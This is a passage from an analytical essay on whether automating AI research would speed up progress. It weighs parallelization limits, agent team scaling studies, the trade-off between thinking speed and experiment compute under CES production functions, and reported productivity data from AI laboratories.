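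Autoresearch is close to hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings that researchers fix before training. Kahn reports that some critics saw it as a rediscovery of AutoML, methods that have automated such searches for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. Both points are fair, but nearly all the improvements SkyPilot describes were new values for existing settings. Bandit theory predicts that a few large rounds will do well on that kind of problem, so the ninefold figure is probably too optimistic for research in which results lead to new ideas.

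### The ability to divide research

Karpathy told his followers that the next step was for many agents to collaborate, so that they imitate a research community instead of a single student. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, addresses how far that can go in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In most production, he notes, doubling all the inputs at least doubles the output, because a second factory can do what the first one does. But a second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the work divides into different tasks that people or AI systems can do at the same time and then combine.

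Standard economic models of automated research include diminishing returns to adding researchers but set no limit on how fast progress can go. In a common version, the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a power of ¾, so a thousand times as many researchers make progress 178 times faster, and a million times as many make it about 32,000 times faster. In these models, any advance could take arbitrarily little time with enough researchers.

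Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a factory that builds robots, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. He proposes that progress at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing research and combining the results. For example, if today's tools could support only 100 times as many researchers, the pace would rise at most 32-fold with a power of ¾, and any more researchers would add nothing until the tools improved.

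In his account, AI research faces two such limits. One is the serial depth of experiments, which only better technology, such as faster chips, can compress. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from one another's results.

These limits need not be permanent, because parallelization technology can improve. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. What happens after AI systems take over research therefore depends on how fast this technology improves.

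| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI research is automated |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in effective researchers | Progress accelerates as the standard models predict |
| Slower than that, but faster than technology in general | Progress still accelerates explosively, but takes longer |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than today but does not keep accelerating |

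Trammell does not say which case is most likely, and he thinks hardly anyone has studied the question. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

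Some evidence supports this worry. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning a small base language model into a general assistant. Their assistant matched the one released by the model's developer. The record of their 500 jobs shows that they mostly recombined known methods and settled early on a single recipe.

The argument is mainly about the number of researchers, so it applies more to adding copies than to faster thinking. If a laboratory could use the same chips to run either 50 copies or one system that thinks 50 times as fast, the fast system would do better on research that is hard to divide. Serial depth, the number of experiments that must run one after another, limits both. If agents became very good at sharing what they know, coordination would be less of a problem and serial depth would be the remaining limit.

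Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept part of the criticism. They estimate that a single leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers, if AI systems of expert ability cost about as much to run as today's. They cite Trammell's longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, to say that the standard models may not hold for so many researchers. Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, and at the limit they imply infinite progress in finite time. Chan and colleagues still think that preliminary evidence points to a possible explosion. Their position is compatible with Trammell's because a ceiling on the pace of research might lie far above the present pace, though neither work estimates where.

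### Tests with growing numbers of agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This could help show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Progress on any problem also gets harder as the easy improvements run out, as it did during SkyPilot's eight hours, and fixing the time helps separate this effect from crowding.

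Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) used the right problem but did not vary the number of agents. Its two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours, an average of 42 GPUs over the two weeks.

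The closest match is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 12 problems, including machine learning, fast GPU code and formal proofs. Each agent works for 12 hours, and team members post notes on a shared forum. The researchers tried large teams on four of the problems. Scores rose unevenly as the teams grew, then fell on all four when team size went from 64 to 100 agents. On two of the four, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone.

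Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100 on all four problems, by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues explain this with the statistics of taking the best of several attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each additional independent attempt therefore helps less, but a single large team gets none of this gain. Small teams raise the average quality of an attempt and still leave several attempts to choose from. These results fit Trammell's view that organisation determines how many agents are useful, since reorganising the same 100 agents raised the scores.

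The study also compares adding agents with adding time. On a problem of classifying the nodes of a network, two agents working together for 6 hours beat one agent working for 12. Doubling a lone agent's time raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent raised it by 5.4 points. The extra time probably helped so little because current agents run out of ideas in long sessions. Sequential work may therefore still be the scarce resource despite this result, since the problem could need many steps in sequence even if the agent stopped making useful ones after 6 hours.

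Adding agents has continued to improve results on other kinds of work. *Agensh* (2026) had agents rebuild existing software. On pandoc, a program that converts documents, one agent passed 34% of the tests in six hours, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 agents passed 55%. The last eightfold increase in agents added only four percentage points. Rebuilding software is easier to divide than research, because the agents can work on different functions and the goal is known from the start.

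The benefit of adding agents seems to depend heavily on how well the work divides. *PACE* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which extra agents improved results in financial analysis, which splits into parts, and worsened them in software planning, where the steps depend on each other. Results on autoresearch are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents in parallel did better than one on three problems but gained nothing on an autoresearch task. *AutoScientists* (2026) credits its progress on such a task to parallel work by three teams, which concentrated on the model's architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer. Assigning different directions may have kept those agents from duplicating each other's work.

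*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of one of OpenAI's benchmark results. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents write at the same speed and share the work evenly, four finish about twice as fast as one, and sixteen about four times as fast. The speedup is then roughly the square root of the number of agents. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed a lower speedup as a harsh discount, the number of agents to the power of 0.3, which would make sixteen agents only 2.3 times as fast. But the square-root estimate comes from one benchmark and small groups of agents.

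A smooth trend over small groups of agents can't show whether there is a limit to what adding more agents can achieve. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of AI research agents, with diminishing returns both to the number of agents and to the time they have. The formula fits closely, but it assumes that enough agents would reach a perfect score however little time they had, which Trammell disputes.

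Trammell's longer paper also suggests looking at past improvements. If each improvement to NanoGPT training helps regardless of the others, researchers could have found them all at once. If many work only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order. If Karpathy's 20 improvements were independent, testing them would take 20 runs in one round. Testing every combination of them would take more than a million runs, which would keep SkyPilot's 16 GPUs busy for about 16 months.

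## When more speed stops paying off

Large rounds of experiments compete with fast AI researchers for the same chips. Extra speed always saves at least a little time in the cycle formula, but it can lengthen the cycle when it takes chips away from experiments.

OpenAI has already moved compute towards thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute going to AI models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it could still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any laboratory's research budget goes to running AI models.

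### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose a project has a fixed number of chips, and each unit of thinking speed takes up a share k of them. An AI researcher at speed s then uses a share ks and leaves 1 − ks for experiments. If experiments slow down in proportion, the cycle takes

h/s + e/(1 − ks).

One more unit of speed saves about h/s² days of thinking and adds about ke/(1 − ks)² days to the run. The cycle is shortest when the two are equal, which gives

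best speed = 1/(k + √(ke/h)).

The table uses the running example of three days of thinking and a two-day run, and sets k at 1%, an illustrative value rather than an estimate.

| Thinking speed | Thinking (days) | Run (days) | Cycle (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.02 | 5.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| 11 | 0.27 | 2.25 | 2.52 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 2.86 | 2.96 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 |

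The cycle is shortest at about s = 11. At s = 50, thinking uses half the chips and the cycle takes 4.1 days. At s = 60, the AI system is slightly slower than a person who leaves all the chips to the experiment. A laboratory does not need to hit the best speed exactly, because any speed from 7 to 17 gives a cycle within 3% of the shortest.

If thinking takes a tenth as much compute, so that k is 0.1%, the best speed rises to about 37 and the cycle takes 2.16 days. Another tenfold reduction raises the best speed to 121 but shortens the cycle by only another two and a half hours. The share of chips that thinking should use falls from 11% to 4% and then to 1%, so more compute would be left for experiments even as the researchers got faster.

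The best speed falls as experiments get longer. With k at 1%, it is 26 for six-hour runs and 4.4 for two-week runs. A laboratory that gives every team the same fast model may therefore be wasting chips on the teams with the longest runs.

We can roughly estimate k from Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary company, where AI researchers work at 50 times human speed and use a fifth of the compute. If their compute use is proportional to their speed, k is 0.4% and the best speed is 18 times human speed. Slowing down from 50 to 18 would then shorten the example cycle from 2.6 days to 2.3.

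Among other simplifications, the model reserves the thinking chips for the whole cycle, although a laboratory could lend them to the experiment once it starts. With k at 1% and no time lost in switching, the AI system could think at s = 100 on all the chips and then use them all for the experiment, giving a cycle of 2.03 days. But in a laboratory with many projects, thinking for one project would still take chips from another project's experiment.

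The model also overestimates how much a run slows down when it has fewer chips. Doubling the number of chips typically makes a large training run only 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast, so halving it should not double the run's length. If the run takes 1.65 times as long at s = 50, the cycle is 3.4 days instead of 4.1. However, each extra unit of speed probably takes more chips than the last, which would lower the best speed.

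The most important omission is any effect of more thinking on the experiments themselves. Economists' models of research allow thinking to at least partly replace experiments.

### The cycle formula as a production function

A production function gives the output that a firm gets from its inputs. Most of the debate about compute as a limit on AI research uses a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

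pace of progress = (α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Each quantity is a multiple of its present level, and labour includes the work of AI researchers. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). With an elasticity of 0.5, a firm that minimises its costs uses about 0.5% more compute per unit of labour when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

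The cycle formula belongs to this family. In the running example, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/s), which is the CES function with α = 0.4, ρ = −1 and an elasticity of 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI can accelerate a field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. In the example, these correspond to thinking's 60% share of the cycle, s and ρ.

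When ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling, which is α^(1/ρ) with fixed compute and unlimited labour. In his article for Forethought, Davidson argues that the most likely values of ρ for AI research lie between −0.2 and 0. The table keeps the experiment's weight at 40% and treats speed as labour.

| ρ | Elasticity | Speedup at s = 10 | Speedup at s = 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (cycle formula) | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
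| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 98 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 10.5 | None |

The ceilings of 2.5 and 98 come from different assumptions about how far thinking can replace experiments. With ρ = −1, the researcher runs the same experiment however much thinking time is available, while with ρ = −0.2, extra thinking keeps reducing the need for experiments. The ten-cycle project suggests how large that reduction would have to be. When better choices cut its ten two-day runs to six one-day runs, its speedup at s = 50 was 7.9, close to the 7.2 in the table for ρ = −0.2.

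The ceilings also vary much more than the speedups a laboratory would see at s = 50, which differ by only a factor of three. With ρ = −0.2, even a millionfold increase in labour gives a speedup of 62. The ceiling of 98 is therefore a poor guide to the speedup from systems that think 50 times faster than people.

The weight matters as much as ρ, and even a modest change in it has a large effect. Davidson uses 50%, which lowers the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 98 to 32. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a firm minimises its costs, an input's weight at present levels equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling is 7.6 and the speedup at s = 50 is 2.7. That estimate covers the training of finished models as well as experiments, so two-thirds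 is probably not the right weight for research alone.

### What the functions leave out about time

CES functions usually measure labour as one total, so 50 researchers at human speed count the same as one researcher at s = 50. They treat compute the same way, so doubling it doubles the input whether each experiment takes half as long or the laboratory runs twice as many at once. But when each step depends on the last, only shorter experiments reliably reduce the wait.

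A ceiling from such a function therefore applies to the pace of progress across a laboratory, and a single line of research may have a much lower ceiling. Trammell's article for Epoch AI partly addresses this by adding a parameter for how far research can run in parallel. Chan and colleagues likewise list limited compute and slow processes as separate obstacles. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and they say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, could hold back progress.

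In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), compute only runs the AI researchers. The paper leaves the division of compute between researchers and experiments to future research. Its baseline elasticity, 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83, measures how easily some research tasks replace others, so it can't simply stand in for the elasticity between thinking and experiments. If we used that range anyway, the ceiling in the example could be anywhere from 1, meaning no speedup, to almost 90.

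### Estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

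Their method assumes that companies minimise costs. As compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more of it per employee, and the size of that response is the elasticity. If a 1% change in relative prices leads to a 2% change in compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. Labour can make up for fixed compute without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but fixed compute puts a ceiling on progress if it is below 1.

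Whitfill and Wu estimated two versions of the model. In the first, the inputs to research are labour and compute, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which means they are good substitutes. In the second, the inputs are labour and the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute for training the largest models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

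If thinking becomes 50 times faster (s = 50) and experiments have a 40% weight, the first elasticity estimate, taken literally, implies that research becomes about 24 times faster. An elasticity of zero implies no speedup.

The same history can produce both answers. Suppose a company's wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the company buys 100 times as much compute per employee in response. A tenfold price change has led to a hundredfold change in quantity, so the elasticity between compute and labour is 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment then needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the tenfold price rise, so the elasticity between experiments and labour is zero.

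The real companies roughly followed this pattern, spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute while its price fell and the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose. Whether that makes thinking a good substitute depends on whether a researcher needs compute itself or near-frontier experiments, and the spending data don't show which.

The data also have serious gaps. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run, so they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures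 may define training differently. An error in the ratio matters little if it is off by the same factor throughout, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods, and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed close to zero or below it. The estimate for compute was less stable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated compute prices. An estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling because it is below 1, but its margin of error includes values on both sides of 1.

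They favor neither version in the paper. The data for raw compute are better, but if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate so much. Both versions also treat all employees as alike. Over those years, companies could hire more people but not people who thought 50 times faster, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of speed.

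### The dispute over low ceilings

Before these estimates existed, people debating this question relied on studies of other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This gives a ceiling of about six times the present pace in Davidson's version of the function with equal weights. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other fields range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

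Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands or millions. That is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6 or one of 30. If the function fails so far outside the data, we also can't use it to show that progress would continue.

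Davidson also notes that inputs can replace each other more easily in the long run. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms given a lot of extra labour can't use it well at first, but later invent methods that suit it. Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. Some changes, such as adding more checks before each run, would be quick, but checking the results of small experiments against large ones would take as long as before.

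The usual estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson expects bottlenecks to be weaker when workers become more numerous, smarter and faster together than when only their number grows. For speed, this applies only to the thinking between experiments, because serial depth limits faster researchers as much as it limits extra copies.

Much of Davidson's case rests on his judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and that one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He bases this on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking, such as running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and finding better ideas. Many of these options have no close equivalent in a factory. Still, the height of the ceiling is what is in dispute, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could defend a low one. A ceiling of 2.5 follows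 from ordinary arithmetic for a single project with fixed experiments, but it is harder to believe for a whole laboratory, which can choose projects that suit its strengths.

The CES function treats compute and researchers alike, which is awkward for sceptics. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited compute with the present number of researchers would also speed up progress only about sixfold. At that elasticity, companies should have spent a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they spent a larger share. Sceptics can reply that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which have become more expensive. Their low limit on the speedup then depends on the claim that small experiments are a poor guide to large ones.

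Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to hold back an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. He says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until research labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but under his own formula it seems to matter sooner. With equal weights, ten times as much labour gives a speedup of 2.8 at −0.2 and 3.2 at 0, while a thousand times as much gives 10 and 32.

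He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He means that better software alone would, in less than a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He calls the article a rough research note and says he could change his mind. His arguments are enough to reject ρ = −1 as a description of a whole laboratory, but not to establish ρ = −0.2.

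### Testing whether to buy more speed

A laboratory can decide how to use its next few chips without knowing ρ. It can compare the time the chips would save by speeding up thinking with the time they would save by running experiments. The table shows this comparison for the small model, with k at 1%, when one percentage point of the compute moves from experiments to thinking.

| Present speed | Thinking time saved per cycle | Time added to the run |
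|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 39 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 1 hour |

At s = 5, the laboratory should move more chips from experiments to faster thinking, but it should stop soon after s = 10. At s = 30, it should move chips back to experiments. In this model, the laboratory can judge its speed by comparing thinking's share of the cycle with its share of the compute. At the best speed the two shares are equal, at about 11%. More speed will help if thinking takes up half the cycle but a tenth of the compute. A laboratory where thinking takes up 3% of the cycle and a third of the compute has put too many chips into speed.

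The table's estimates need correcting for real experiments, because extra chips may not shorten every part of the turnaround. If they can't shorten half of a run's turnaround, moving chips to that run saves about half as much time as the table shows. If most of the wait is queueing, a few more chips may save far more time than the table shows. A laboratory can measure both effects by changing the chip allocation for some projects, preferably chosen at random, and leaving the others unchanged.

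Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that give teams random amounts of research labour and compute, but note that these would be expensive. Using AI labour instead of people would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

Doubling the labour may be too small a change to reveal much about ρ. In the running example, it gives a speedup of 1.43 with ρ = −1 and 1.50 with ρ = −0.2, and no manager can judge progress that precisely. With ten times the labour, the gap is larger, with speedups of 2.2 and 3.5. The questions should also cover faster-thinking researchers as well as more researchers, because the answers could differ widely for work with many sequential steps.

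The laboratory should compare systems by the time to a finished result rather than the time per cycle. With k at 1%, ten cycles of the running example take 25 days at s = 11 and 41 days at s = 50, so a comparison of cycle times favours the slower system. But if only the faster system had enough thinking time to find the plan with six one-day runs, each run would take two days on half the chips, and the project would finish in 12 days.

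## Measured effects of AI help on research speed

AI companies have already made the coding part of research much faster, so their records offer some evidence of how much this speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

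Anthropic's estimates of overall progress are much lower. In a passage that Kwa (2026) quotes, the company wrote in April 2026 that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In his simplest model, producing 8 times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can make up for other work. It is lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or helps mostly with unimportant code.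 Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

A laboratory's progress also depends on compute. Kwa borrows a rule from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Under this rule, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same compute, research goes 1.77 times as fast, so a laboratory could produce eight times as much code and still make less than twice the progress. To double research speed, researchers would have to get 3.5 times as much done.

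The cycle formula measures waiting time, which the exponent on compute does not. If coding takes up half of the three thinking days in the running example and becomes eight times faster, thinking time falls from three days to about 1.7.

| What limits the cycle, apart from coding | Before (days) | After (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other thinking and the experiment | 5 | 3.7 | 1.36 |
| Other thinking only | 3 | 1.7 | 1.78 |
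| The experiment only | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.60 |

Either limit alone keeps the speedup below 2. We would therefore expect a small overall gain whether experiments were the bottleneck or took no time at all.

The eightfold rise in code can't come from faster cycles alone. If each experiment needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would shorten the example cycle only from 5 days to 3.5, raising code output to 1.43 times its previous level. Anthropic's engineers must also be working on more things at once, writing more code per experiment, or writing code that has little to do with experiments. Anthropic gives an example of the last: in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Though useful, the fixes probably did not bring any experimental result forward by much.

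### A task with quick feedback

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark lists the results and notes that the code runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

| Model | Date | Speed of the final code, compared with the original |
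|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The score measures how fast the finished code runs, not how long Mythos Preview took to write it, and a person who kept going after eight hours would probably improve the code further. The score therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview does research 13 times as fast as a person.

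Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The same speedup in a laboratory's own training code would cut a two-day run to 55 minutes, but laboratories have already put a lot of work into their code. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code running at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

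For its work on the "expenditure horizon", METR tested agents on code that people had already optimised, a NanoGPT speedrun record that trained the model in about 86 seconds. In six long runs, agents had continuous access to four machines with H100 chips. The agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains from two older models disappeared on retesting.

The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. METR estimated it at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. People spend very roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement, so even $3,000 corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2%. Feedback was quick in both tests, which suggests that their results differed so much mainly because earlier researchers had left more to find in one than in the other.

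### How agents divide their time

The cycle formula requires the shares of an agent's time spent thinking and waiting. For autoresearch, SkyPilot's split of one minute thinking to five minutes waiting limits the gain from faster thinking to a factor of 1.2. METR instead reports shares of cost, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most NanoGPT runs. We can't infer the split of time from this, because an agent that uses four machines at once pays for four machine-hours in every hour it waits. METR thinks cheaper experiments would have cut the cost of each improvement but probably not raised the best result. If so, the agents were limited more by a shortage of good ideas than by a shortage of experiments.

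An older benchmark, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), allows an indirect estimate of waiting time. It compared 61 human experts with agents based on models of that time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven machine learning tasks with the same hardware. The agents produced and tested solutions over ten times faster than the experts.

A cycle can become more than ten times faster only if the ceiling 1 + h/e is above 10. Waiting must then take up less than a tenth of the human cycle, or less than 48 minutes of an eight-hour session. The 48-minute limit assumes that agents and people ran equally long tests, and it will be too low if the agents tested their solutions less thoroughly.

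When Wijk and colleagues compared AI agents with human experts, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts narrowly beat the agents, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. Waiting can't explain why the agents fell behind, because they had the same machines and were getting results faster. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero. Current models are far more capable, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat the number of completed cycles as a measure of progress. Wijk and colleagues also note that their tasks have shorter feedback loops than real research engineering, so researchers in a laboratory probably spend a larger share of their time waiting.

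### OpenAI's figures on agents and experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase. The figure also does not measure how long each experiment takes from start to finish.

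Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If an agent can do a six-hour task with half an hour of work but waits two hours for someone to answer a question, its speedup falls from 12 times to 2.4 times. A faster model or more chips would hardly help, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting for the answer.

Agents have also reduced some of the time researchers spend waiting for each other. OpenAI reports fewer requests in one of its main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped the sessions to work on other improvements. Agents seem to be removing some of the "blockers" that Owen's interviewee described.

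OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. An episode in August 2026 gives this some support. New security restrictions on GPT-6 Astra cut the number of GPUs that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class by 59% in one week. Researchers gave more GPUs to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other experiments ready to run. This suggests that chips were scarce, but it doesn't show how long those experiments had been waiting or whether they were as valuable as the ones they replaced.

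### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than Opus 4.7.

They calculate how much a one-point gain in a model's ability must raise research effort to produce another one-point gain. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points of ability, so the first point must raise research effort by at least about 15% to produce another.

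The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude's score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, the gain in output that Anthropic's researchers credited to AI rose from almost nothing to a factor of four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so each point gained leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, and the effect fades.

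Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely too high. It also describes what people get done with AI, which is only part of research effort. Using Kwa's figure of 1.77 for the whole laboratory instead gives less than 4% per point.

These averages could hide a recent increase. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. If research effort had doubled over the last four points alone, the current figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

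If experiments still take as long to run, each doubling of thinking speed shortens the research cycle by less than the one before. A laboratory would therefore gain less from each faster model, unless the model also chose better experiments.

### Other explanations for the gap

Human review may be slowing research. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck as engineers produce more code, and that employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. It has added an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automation can do some of the checking, but people still largely decide which results to trust.

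Agents also make mistakes. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. When an agent's mistake forces an experiment to restart, anyone who measures only total waiting time can't distinguish the delay from a slow experiment.

Poor choices could waste much of the extra speed. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that can often correct a bad decision is not necessarily ready to make all the decisions. Kwa's worry about code that people would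 never have bothered to write by hand is similar, because such code can be correct and still add very little to research.

Finally, the gap may be partly measurement error. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, and Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

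Outsiders can't easily check the low estimate of overall progress either. Anthropic has not published its method, according to Kwa. It shared some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration with METR, but not with the public.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help show whether research has sped up, but not where the time goes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the length of a development cycle as one quantity to measure. For each experiment, a laboratory could record when the code was ready, when the job entered the queue, when it started and finished, and when someone acted on the result.

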